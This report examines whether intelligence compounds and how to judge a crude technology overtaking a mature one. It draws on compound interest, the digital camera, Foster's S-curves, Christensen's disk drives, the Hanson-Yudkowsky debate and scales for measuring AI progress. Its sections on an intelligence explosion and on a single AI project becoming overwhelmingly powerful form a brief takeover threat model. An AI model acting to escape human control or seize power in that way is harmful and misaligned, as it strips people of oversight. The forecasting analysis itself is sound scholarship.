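# Does Intelligence Compound? Judging How Fast a New Technology Gains on an Older System

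## The two questions and the ideas needed to answer them

New technologies are often worse at first than the ones they later replace. They tend to cost more, break more often and do the job badly, while the older ones have had decades or centuries of refinement. Whether a new technology catches up depends on how fast each one improves, and for how long. In this report, the newcomer is the new technology, and the established system is the older, more developed system that does the same work. Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) is now the newcomer and human intelligence the established system, because AI is young, still trails in some kinds of work though it is well ahead in others, and is improving much faster.

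Two questions underlie that argument. The first is whether intelligence grows as savings do at compound interest, with each gain helping to produce the next. The second is how anyone can tell, early on, that a crude new technology will pass a mature system. Answering one does not settle the other, since savings compound without overtaking anything, and digital cameras overtook film even though they played no part in designing their successors.

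### Savings: what compounding is

Suppose a saver puts $5,000 into an account at 8% a year and leaves it alone for 36 years. If the bank paid interest only on the original deposit, the saver would collect $400 a year and finish with $19,400. If the bank also paid interest on the accumulated interest, the balance would reach about $79,840, a figure from the St. Louis Fed's explainer *How Does Compound Interest Work?* The difference of about $60,000 comes from compounding, which is growth in which each gain adds to the base that produces the next gain.

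The 8% is the growth rate, the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. Savers estimate it with the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage rate. At 8%, money doubles in about nine years, so in 36 years it doubles four times, turning $5,000 into roughly $80,000. At 2%, it doubles only once in that time, so a rate four times as high multiplies the money by sixteen instead of two.

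The exact doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the growth rate written as a fraction. The rule of 72 approximates this well for bank interest but poorly for AI, where some quantities grow tenfold in a year. For tenfold growth (g = 9), the rule gives a doubling time of one month, but the correct answer is 3.6 months.

Intelligence would grow like the savings account if more capable minds or machines were better at producing still more capable ones. The statistician I. J. Good gave this idea its best-known name, the "intelligence explosion", in 1965. But while a bank promises to pay its rate of interest on every dollar, old or new, nothing guarantees that each gain in intelligence will lead to another of the same proportion, because the next improvement may be harder to find.

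### The digital camera: judging a newcomer early

In December 1975 Steven Sasson, a young engineer at Eastman Kodak, got the first digital camera to work. The first person to sit for it said the picture needed work. The camera was the size of a toaster, took black-and-white pictures of 10,000 pixels, and needed 23 seconds to write each one to a cassette tape.

Kodak's managers were also critical. In a talk at the University of Virginia School of Medicine (2019), Sasson recalled describing his invention to them as a calculator with a lens, plus a hobbyist's computer board to show the pictures. A man from marketing asked the price of each. The calculator cost about $400 and the board about $700, and the man pointed out that this $1,100 system took far worse pictures than a $35 Instamatic. Sasson had no reply. He granted in the talk that the experts who had told him over the years why his invention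 would never sell were "right at that moment".

They were right about the level. Sasson's own forecast combined the level with a rate, as he explained in an interview for PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*. He asked Kodak's research laboratories how many pixels would match the poorest consumer film format then on sale, and they told him two million for colour. He applied Moore's law, the tendency of the number of components on a chip to double about every two years, and arrived at 15 to 20 years. Going from 10,000 pixels to two million is a factor of 200, or between seven and eight doublings, which take a little over 15 years at two years each and about 19 years at two and a half years each.

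Kodak launched its first digital camera 18 years after the prototype. Sasson calls his estimate lucky, with good reason, because he had not foreseen that sensors would gain about a million pixels a year from the late 1990s. Whether the estimate was right also depends on the measure used to date the crossover, the moment when a newcomer equals the established system. Sasson compared pixels, but the crossover in shipments came years later than his estimate would suggest. Kodak began selling digital cameras to the mass market only in 2001, as The Spokesman-Review reported in 2005, and the University of Tokyo's *From film to digital* shows shipments of digital cameras overtaking those of film cameras at around the same time, after some 160 years of film.

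One success is limited evidence. People remember Sasson's camera because it succeeded, and many crude inventions have stayed crude. But the case does establish that a newcomer can pass a mature system without having a feedback loop of its own. The chip industry was improving for other reasons, and those improvements made the camera better.

### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

Three quantities each start at 100 and grow for five periods. The first gains 10 every period. The second gains 10% every period. The third gains a percentage that rises each period, from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%.

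| Period | Adds 10 (linear) | Adds 10% (exponential) | Adds a rising percentage (super-exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 132 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 | 172 |
| 4 | 140 | 146 | 240 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 360 |

After one period the paths are identical. After two, the linear and exponential paths differ by a single point, which is smaller than any realistic measurement error. Early judgement is difficult mainly because the paths differ most in later periods, which nobody has observed yet.

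The three paths are easier to tell apart by their doubling times than by the raw numbers. On the linear path, the growth rate falls from 10% in the first period to about 7% in the fifth, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The quantity takes ten periods to reach 200 and another twenty to reach 400. On the exponential path, every doubling takes 7.3 periods. On the super-exponential path, the quantity reaches 200 after about three and a half periods and 400 less than two periods later.

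Some of the best-known models of super-exponential growth show singular growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date, but a rising growth rate is not enough to produce this. Ord (2026) illustrates the point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with almost the same example as the last column, a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is extremely fast but finite at every date.

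Real processes also run into limits, so growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Ord expects any intelligence explosion to flatten too, though possibly only after capabilities have risen by many orders of magnitude. An eventual ceiling is therefore little help in predicting the next few years.

### Faster growth, compounding growth and a rising growth rate

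People arguing about AI tend to confuse three claims, none of which implies the next: that the new technology is growing faster than the established system, that its growth compounds, and that its growth rate is rising.

A newcomer that starts at 20 and gains 10 each period will never catch up with an established system that starts at 1,000 and grows by 3% each period. The newcomer grows by 50% in the first period, which looks impressive but reflects its small base. It gains only 10 while the established system gains 30, so the gap widens. Because the newcomer's gains don't compound, its growth rate falls as its base grows, and after 32 periods it is below 3%.

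An exponential curve is better evidence that intelligence compounds, but even that does not show that the newcomer's own gains are causing the growth, as the claim requires. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates the growth of "effective compute", the computing power available to AI after allowing for better algorithms. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investors spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need about a third of the computing for the same result. Multiplied together, these make 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. Effective compute could grow at that rate even if AI systems contributed nothing to AI research, as long as investors kept paying and human researchers kept finding improvements.

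Compounding also doesn't make the growth rate rise. The savings account compounds for 36 years and grows by 8% in the last year, just as it did in the first. If the bank lowered the rate slightly every year, the account would still compound, but at a slower and slower rate.

A growth rate that really is rising can have more than one explanation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that length has been doubling about every four months, where it used to double every seven. Yearly growth has therefore risen from a little over threefold to about eightfold. AI speeding up its own development could explain the rise, but so could companies spending more or finding a better training method.

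The ambiguity is clearer with revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, an average factor of about 1.7 per quarter, and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. This steep rise in the growth rate doesn't mean that Anthropic's models became three times as intelligent in three months.

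Upheaval does not require a rising rate. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year. So a critic who shows that growth is not super-exponential has refuted one claim, but may not have refuted the most important one.

### Two senses of intelligence

"Intelligence" has two meanings that need to be kept separate. In the narrow sense, it is the ability of one mind or machine to reason, learn, remember and plan. In the broad sense, it is the ability of a whole society, with its tools, institutions and stored knowledge, to reach its goals.

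In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The broad sense extends this definition, which they meant for a single agent, to a whole society. A society's intelligence is quite different from anything an IQ test measures. People 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no number of them could have sent a rocket to the moon.

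Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and argue that the great leaps of the past came from social organisation, through language, writing, law and bureaucracy, and hardly at all from better individual minds. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. In that respect, the system was more intelligent than he was. The essay is short and contains no measurements, but it raises a problem for anyone who speaks of AI reaching "human level", because that could mean the level of the scribe or of the system.

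Genewein and colleagues use both. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches a median individual on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify the date because better tools make people more capable, so the bar would otherwise keep rising.

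Both answers depend on which sense of intelligence is meant. One human brain barely improves from century to century, so almost any newcomer that keeps improving without a ceiling will eventually pass it. A society does improve, and since AI is among its tools, each advance in AI also raises the level that AI has to reach. The capacity of societies has clearly compounded over the long run, because tools help to make better tools and each generation inherits what the last one learned. But that history does not show that a single program's cognitive ability will compound as it rewrites itself. That conclusion needs an extra premise, because the capacity of a society and the cognitive ability of one machine are different things.

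### What depends on the answers

AI companies are already planning around these questions. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, one of Anthropic's scenarios has AI systems improving themselves at a pace limited only by computing power, and the company wants the world to have the option of a pause. How urgent such measures are depends on which column of the table AI belongs in. Genewein and colleagues think that tenfold yearly growth in effective compute could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best systems can do, and that AI research done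 by AI could in principle make that growth super-exponential. They add that it is hard to tell at the outset, when a forecast would be most useful, whether the forces speeding up progress are stronger than those slowing it down.

A judgement about any newcomer, AI included, can take the problem in this order:

1. Ask why the newcomer should be able to overtake at all, and which of its early weaknesses are likely to pass.
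2. Choose what to measure and on which scale, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.
3. Compare the two growth rates and estimate the crossover, for which there is a short formula.
4. Set the estimate against the history of economic growth, the longest record there is of a society's capacity speeding up and slowing down.
5. Decide whether gains in intelligence produce further gains, and how long each trip round that loop takes.
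6. Estimate the returns to AI research: how many times its output doubles when the total effort put into it doubles.
7. Apply the results to AI and human intelligence, where the scale is in dispute, the trends are short and the established system is building the newcomer, and only then decide how much the evidence supports.

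## Why a simple newcomer can overtake a mature system

People who expect a crude technology to win, whether they are writing about disk drives or about AI, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The newcomer starts out simple and does the job worse than the established system. To check this, compare the two on the quality that most users care about, such as the sharpness of a picture.
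2. The newcomer has an advantage that the established system cannot copy. The evidence should be a reason why copying would be impossible or ruinous. It is much weaker evidence that the makers of the old system have not bothered to copy it yet.
3. Some users value that advantage enough to put up with the poor performance. Only regular use shows this, because people applaud demonstrations of things they never buy.
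4. Those users supply revenue and experience, which improve the newcomer. The record should show performance rising as use grows, and ideally who paid for the improvements.
5. The established system is near its limits, or has become hard to change. The sign to look for is that each improvement costs more than the last.
6. The newcomer therefore passes the established system. This needs evidence about both systems' rates of improvement, and about how far the newcomer can go.

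Even if the first five statements are true, the sixth does not follow from them. A newcomer that levels off at 80% of the established system's performance will never overtake it, however promising its early years. A newcomer can also overtake an established system without meeting all five conditions. Sasson's camera had no paying users for years, but the technology improved anyway because the chip industry was improving.

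### Foster's S-curves

The idea that old technologies run into limits owes much to Richard Foster, a management consultant who in 1986 described technologies as following successive S-curves. His curves plot performance against the effort put into a technology, so a neglected technology can stay at the bottom of its curve for decades. The curve is flat early on because researchers are still learning what works, and flat again later because each gain takes more effort as the technology nears its limit. Foster warned that established firms fail when they stay with the old technology too long.

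The most common formula for an S-curve shows why such firms can't easily solve their problems by spending more. One more unit of effort adds kP(1 − P/L) to performance, where P is the present level, L is the limit and k is a constant. Suppose the established system stands at 90 with a limit of 100, the newcomer stands at 30 with a limit of 300, and k is the same for both. A unit of effort then adds 9k to the established system and 27k to the newcomer, so the newcomer improves three times as much even though it is only a third as good. Earlier, when the newcomer stood at 5, a unit of effort added only about 4.9k to it, and the same effort improved the established system nearly twice as much.

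The weak point in this reasoning is the limit, L. Sometimes physics sets this limit. For example, a filament lamp makes light by getting hot, so it has to waste much of its energy. More often, people infer a limit because progress has slowed, and that inference is unreliable. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) traced 36 technologies in seven markets, from lighting and computer memory to painkillers, and found that most of them stood still for years and then jumped, rather than improving along an S-curve. Their 2005 study of 14 technologies in four industries had reached a similar result, and the paths of rival technologies in it sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed.

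In lighting, an old technology regained the lead. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them. Then, after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in front. An engineer who had fitted an S-curve during the stagnation would have concluded too early that gas discharge had reached its limit.

### Christensen's disk drives

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known account of how an inferior product gets the users it needs to survive. In 1980 a new company, Seagate, began selling 5.25-inch disk drives that held 5 or 10 megabytes. Minicomputer makers, the main customers for 8-inch drives, had no use for the smaller drives because they wanted 40 or 60 megabytes. Desktop computer makers bought them because they needed a drive that would fit inside a small machine. Their orders paid for better small drives,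 whose capacity grew faster than the minicomputer makers' needs. By the later 1980s a small drive held enough for a minicomputer too, and the 8-inch drive lost its market.

The small drives didn't have to beat the large ones on capacity to win. Once they held enough data for the job, their size and convenience mattered more. So a newcomer may meet its users' needs years before it matches the established system, if it ever does. The same could happen with AI, since an employer who needs only adequate translations may stop paying for excellent ones.

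Seagate's advantage was also less secure than the second step of the argument requires. Christensen's own *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992) attributes the attacker's advantage to architectural innovation, which changes how the parts of a product fit together, rather than to better components. Established makers knew how to build a small drive but had little reason to try, because their best customers did not want one. A business that seems unable to copy a newcomer often just has no reason to do so yet. That kind of advantage can disappear as soon as the newcomer starts to take customers.

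In his 1997 book, *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen wrote that new entrants had led the industry in every instance of disruptive technology. Sood and Tellis tested the wider theory and found little support for it. Established firms introduced 53% of the technologies that started out worse than the leading one. Only 12% of those inferior technologies were cheaper than the leading technology at launch, although low price is a large part of their appeal in the theory. Entrants with an initially inferior technology accounted for 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the leading one in performance.

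The 8% figure is the share of all overtakings that began in the way Christensen described, not the chance that a newcomer of this kind will succeed. Sood and Tellis count a technology as new only if it uses a different scientific principle, and they have good evidence that Christensen's pattern is not the usual one across such technologies. But they treat magnetic disk drives of every size as one technology, so they did not test whether he was right about disk drives, his main example.

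### Why old systems become hard to change

A system can stop improving well short of any physical limit because it has become too complicated to change. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, gives several examples. His blog post *Opinion Entrenchment* describes genes that change much less once large and valuable systems of other genes depend on them, and laws that become harder to change as people rely on precedents. He also sees this at his own university, where the division into disciplines and classes once made sense but now mostly reflects inertia. In a podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he argues that large computer programs rot too, and that although programmers can delay this by reorganising the code, "in the end we usually just throw them away".

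The number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, while a system of 100 parts has 4,950. With ten times as many parts, an engineer could have 110 times as many interactions to check before changing anything. Good designers keep most pairs from interacting by dividing the system into modules with few connections between them, but every shortcut across a module boundary brings back some of the problem. The designers of a newcomer with 10 parts have so few interactions to check that they can still reconsider every part.

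Hanson's mechanism explains why old systems improve slowly, but that doesn't mean anything will replace them. The connections that make a system hard to change also make it hard to remove. His university, for example, still has its disciplines. Most of today's phones and servers run software whose design comes from Unix, an operating system that dates from 1969, and programmers have built so much on that design that starting again looks less attractive each year.

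Hanson also cites turnover in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Half of its firms were not in it 20 years ago, and he takes this as a sign that older firms rot. But mergers and the rapid growth of younger companies would produce turnover even if the older firms were as capable as ever. A better test would be to follow one system over time and check whether changes of similar size took more and more work. The same test would eventually apply to the newcomer, since it acquires connections of its own as it adds the features that a large market requires.

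### Genes, brains, culture and machines

The argument about intelligence applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale. In this argument, genes, brains, culture and machines are successive ways of accumulating improvements, and each starts small in a world shaped by an older one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins before life existed. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not make the next star burn longer, so no improvement could build on another.

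The first molecule that copied itself changed this. Some of its copies contained errors, a few of those errors produced better copiers, and the better copiers made errors too. Any one mountain probably outweighed all the early self-copying molecules combined, but Yudkowsky thinks their weight mattered very little. Their copying was a search in which each success became the starting point for the next, and no other process then worked this way.

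Brains then provided a faster way to search for designs than evolution. People can invent a gun within one generation, while evolution takes many to develop a lion's claws. Yudkowsky notes that a human brain routinely outdoes the evolution of whole species that weigh a million times as much. Machines would be the next step, with the added advantage that they might redesign the system that does the searching.

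Hanson restated the argument so that he could answer it. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. The machine's intelligence should therefore grow faster, and "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins", whatever its initial disadvantage. That conclusion holds only if the faster growth continues, which requires the machine's gains to compound. Yudkowsky replied with his own version, which depends entirely on how strongly a machine's ideas improve its ability to have more ideas. The overtaking argument does not establish that this feedback is strong enough for gains to compound.

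The two also disagreed about which events belong in the sequence. Hanson listed animal brains, humans, farming and industry, because faster growth followed each. Yudkowsky called this "the wrong list" and said farming set too low a standard. He counted two takeovers before AI, by the first self-copying molecule and by human brains, which went on to produce both farming and industry.

Hanson has since argued that culture, the skills and knowledge people learn from one another, should be considered alongside genes and brains. Humans have had large brains for about half a million years, he says, so brain size cannot explain why they recently began improving so much faster than other animals. They differed in having the kind of brain that allowed culture to take off. He adds that innovation consists of inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading them has usually mattered more.

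Critics reply that culture only passes ideas between brains. Some individual brain still has to understand each idea, so a library would not give apes human abilities. The critics also point to chess, which people learned for centuries by studying one another's games. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules, and within a day of playing against itself it was stronger than any human.

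Chess suits the critics' case unusually well because a program can easily play millions of games and the rules determine who has won. Testing a new drug or law may take years, so in those fields it helps a great deal to inherit the results of other people's attempts. Hanson explains the human past better, because people with brains of about the same size have lived in societies of very different ability. But his evidence comes from people, who die after a few decades and pass on what they know slowly, through speech and writing. A machine might not need culture for the same reasons.

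The dispute affects what kind of overtaking to expect. If progress comes mainly from improvements accumulated across a whole society, a single AI project would have to discover more than everyone else combined, and would probably gain more by trading with the rest of the world. If it comes mainly from better individual minds, one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

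### What machines and people each have to offer

Three advantages of AI come up repeatedly in these arguments, and the simplest is copying. A society needs more than 20 years to raise and train each new engineer. Once a company has trained an AI system, it can copy the file in minutes and run as many copies as it can find and pay for hardware to support. But a thousand copies are worth less than a thousand people who would make different mistakes, because the copies all have the same blind spots.

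Yudkowsky put the most weight on the advantage of speed. He argued that the historical rate of progress in computer chips came from human engineers, whose neurons all ran at the same speed. If better-designed minds ran a million times faster, progress should speed up, even if nobody could say by how much. His reasoning is persuasive for work that is mostly thinking. But when researchers must wait for cells to grow or a factory to open, faster thought helps them choose better experiments but does little to shorten the wait.

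The third advantage is shared learning. When developers build a lesson into a model, every copy of the new version has it, whereas a medical school must teach the same lesson to each new class. This may be the most important of the three advantages if Hanson is right that the spread of innovations has usually mattered more than their invention. His own theory would then be a reason to expect rapid progress from machines, provided they had enough lessons worth sharing.

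People, on the other hand, have bodies and can work in places that nobody designed for machines. They can own property, sign contracts and answer for their mistakes in court. Their institutions also hold a vast amount of practical knowledge, much of it unwritten. Hanson illustrates the value of that knowledge with Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Despite the team's apparent advantages, its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

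Hanson concludes that a few great insights are seldom enough, because useful tools also depend on thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. Yudkowsky found the comparison with AI "flabbergasting". He attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further, and thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Both explanations fit Engelbart's case. His ideas did eventually spread through other people's products, so the case gives reason to doubt that a small group will pull far ahead with a new technology, but little reason to doubt the technology itself.

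Whether the established system can copy AI's advantages depends on whether "intelligence" refers to a single human mind or to a society. A brain cannot duplicate itself or run a thousand times faster, but a society can buy machines that do. Established firms often respond to new technologies in this way, and Sood and Tellis found that they were more likely than entrants to make a new technology overtake an old one. The second step of the argument is therefore strong when the rival is a single human mind, but much weaker when the rival is a society that uses AI, at least as long as people keep control of the machines they buy.

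### The newcomers that people forget

Writers usually draw their examples of overtaking from the technologies that succeeded, which can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose that 10 of every 100 crude newcomers eventually succeed, and that business books describe 9 of the successes and 1 of the failures. A reader of those books would put the success rate at 90% when it is 10%. Reading more stories chosen the same way would not correct the error.

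Magnetic bubble memory was a newcomer that failed. It stored data as tiny magnetised spots that moved through a thin film, so it needed no moving parts and kept its contents when the power was off. In the 1970s, several large electronics companies expected it to replace disk drives, and it found users who needed memory that could survive dust and vibration. But disk drives and memory chips were far from their limits and kept getting better and cheaper. Most of the big American makers gave up on bubble memory in the 1980s. In the 1970s, its supporters could have told much the same story about it that Christensen later told about small disk drives.

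The remedy is to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. Sood and Tellis did this by studying every technology ever sold in their seven markets, including several that never got beyond a niche. Of the 36 technologies, 55% passed the leading technology's performance at some point. Only 22% also led to a firm using the new technology overtaking the largest firm using the old one.

A 55% success rate is high enough to take newcomers seriously, but it is a poor estimate of any particular newcomer's chances. The sample leaves out every technology that failed before going on sale, which makes success look more common than it is. It also includes technologies that started out better than the leader and so never had to catch up.

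Another bias works in the opposite direction, because some technologies that had not passed the leader just needed more time. The lighting data end in 2000, when the light-emitting diode (LED), which the electronics company RCA had brought to the lighting market in 1971, had not yet passed the leading lamps. An analyst judging at that point would have grouped LEDs with failures such as bubble memory, but they have since become the ordinary choice for lighting a home.

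Outperforming an old technology does not remove it from the market either. Filament lamps were still outselling their rivals when Sood and Tellis wrote in 2010, long after other lamps had surpassed them in performance. Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James (2021), in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, likewise conclude that disruption "is not a given" and that old and new technologies can coexist for a long time, partly because some customers use both. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they are predicting performance, sales or the disappearance of the old system, since these can be decades apart.

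The overtaking argument shows that a newcomer can pass a mature system, however large or old the system's lead, so listing what AI still does badly is not enough to dismiss it. But in 1975 the argument fitted bubble memory and the digital camera about equally well. Their different outcomes depended on how fast each improved compared with its rival, and how much room the rival had left to improve. Both have to be measured, and the result depends on which quality is measured. In 1980, for example, Seagate's drive held far fewer megabytes than established drives but was already smaller.

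## Choosing what to measure and on which scale

Nobody disputed the size or capacity of Seagate's drives, because everyone agreed on the units. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so anyone who wants to say that it grew by 10% must first choose a quantity to represent it, and then a scale for measuring that quantity. The choice of scale gets less attention, but it can turn a straight line into an exponential curve without any change in the machines.

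### Which numbers can grow by 10%

When a room warms from 10°C to 20°C, the Celsius reading doubles. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50°F to 68°F, a rise of 36%. On the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the rise is about 3.5%. All three readings are accurate, but the percentages differ because Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at an arbitrary point, so a percentage change on either scale depends partly on where its zero was placed.

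In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they allow. A ranking gives only an order, so the gap between first and second place on a leaderboard may be tiny or enormous. Differences in Celsius are meaningful, so we can say that a room warmed twice as much on Tuesday as on Monday. To say that something grew by 10%, we need a scale with meaningful ratios, which requires a true zero. Money, length and working time have such scales, but IQ does not. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 by convention, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

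Researchers disagree even about how to rank AI systems by intelligence. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. By that definition, a program that learned decent chess from a hundred games might outrank a much stronger one that needed a hundred million. Ord points out that if researchers agreed on a ranking, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

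### Chess progress on three scales

Chess players use the Elo rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player. In general, a lead of D points gives odds of 10^(D/400). Suppose that a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 40 points a year. Each year multiplies its odds by 10^(40/400), or about 1.26, so a steady 40 points a year is also a 26% yearly rise in the odds. Ignoring draws, the program's record looks like this:

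| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 15 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The Elo lead grows linearly, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the percentage of games won levels off as if the program were reaching a limit. An enthusiast and a sceptic could each choose a measure that supports their view and report it accurately.

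The first two columns are related by a logarithm. If a quantity A grows exponentially at rate k, then

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

ln A(t) = ln A₀ + kt

and the second line is a straight line with slope k. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. Ord complains that papers contrast the merely linear progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed player. Nor does a rise from 2,000 to 2,200 Elo points make a program 10% better. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged and turn that 10% into less than 7%.

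Claims about diminishing returns have the same weakness. Ord gives the example of a score that rises as t^10 on one scale and therefore as 10 log t on a logarithmic one. Its yearly gains grow on the first scale and shrink on the second, so anyone who says that AI progress is slowing needs to say by what measure.

### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth is super-exponential can depend entirely on the scale. A quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself every year goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100,000,000. This growth is super-exponential because the yearly multiplier itself rises from 10 to 100 to 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the quantity goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. The base-2 logarithm of those numbers goes 0, 1, 2, 3, which is linear growth.

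Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Suppose a quantity equals 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the quantity becomes infinite, both in years. The quantity is 10 a tenth of a year before T, 100 a hundredth of a year before, and 1,000 a thousandth of a year before. Its base-10 logarithm is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also passes every finite level before T. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either one grows without bound, the other must as well. He shows that similar measures always agree on whether growth is singular, so a forecaster who only wants to know that can use either a measure or its logarithm.

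This helps less in practice than in theory. A thousandth of a year is about nine hours, so the logarithm has only reached 3 when nine hours remain. Someone watching progress on that scale would get very little warning.

Measures that are not similar can disagree completely. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a machine runs on average before something goes wrong. Suppose an AI system does one-hour tasks and fails at 10% of them, and its developers cut the failure rate by one percentage point every month. The mean time between failures starts at 10 hours, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten. Meanwhile, the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%. An engineer who plotted only the time between failures would see singular growth, but the system has just stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. Physicists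 had a comparable problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of one contained an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

Ord thinks that the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is a measure of this kind. A system with an infinite horizon could do the sorts of task in the test perfectly at any length. It might still be poor at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas, and another system might still solve much harder problems with much less computing. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) grants that there is a good argument for AGI having an infinite horizon, which would require the horizon to grow super-exponentially at some point. If so, an accelerating horizon is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion,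 because the horizon would also accelerate if developers were removing the last few causes of failure. According to METR, changing how strongly the horizon accelerates in one prominent model moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

### Test scores and pooled indices

People who track AI mostly use five kinds of measure.

| Measure | Units | Main omission | Where it saturates |
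|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Percentage of test tasks solved | Work that is hard to mark | Near 0% and near 100% |
| Pooled capability index | Points from an arbitrary zero | Differences between kinds of ability | When even the newest tests are too easy |
| Time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Work that needs context, judgement or other people | At the longest tasks in the test |
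| Cost of a fixed result | Dollars or hours | Results that were unobtainable before | When the remaining cost is one that AI cannot reduce |
| Share of work automated | Percentage of jobs, hours or wages | Ability that nobody has put to use | At 100% |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Percentage scores have a true zero as a measure of tasks solved, but not as a measure of ability. A system that goes from 90% to 99% solves 10% more tasks and makes 90% fewer errors, so the size of the gain depends on which is counted. A system with no ability can still score 25% by guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can hold a perfect system below 100%.

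Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round saturation by joining many tests into one scale. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and they used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Easy benchmarks separate the weak models and hard ones separate the strong, so the combined scale can cover a range that no single test could.

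The formula is very close to Elo's, with benchmarks in place of opponents, and the scale has the same limitations. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every C and D and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero, and they used the difficulty of one benchmark. Percentage gains depend on that choice. GPT-4, from 2023, is at 1.60 on their scale and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 2.65, which is 66% higher, but with the zero ten points lower it would be 9% higher. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the ratios between gaps, so we can say that o1-mini, at 2.16, came a little over halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

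The best models gained about 0.55 points a year on this index, in roughly a straight line. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts the index into a time horizon, and by that formula a gain of 0.55 points makes the horizon 7.6 times as long. The same models' progress was therefore linear on the index and exponential in time horizon. Converting the index into the odds of success on a single benchmark gives other growth rates. A gain of 0.55 points multiplies the odds by about 1.7 where α is 1 and by about 3 where α is 2, so the index itself has no single growth rate.

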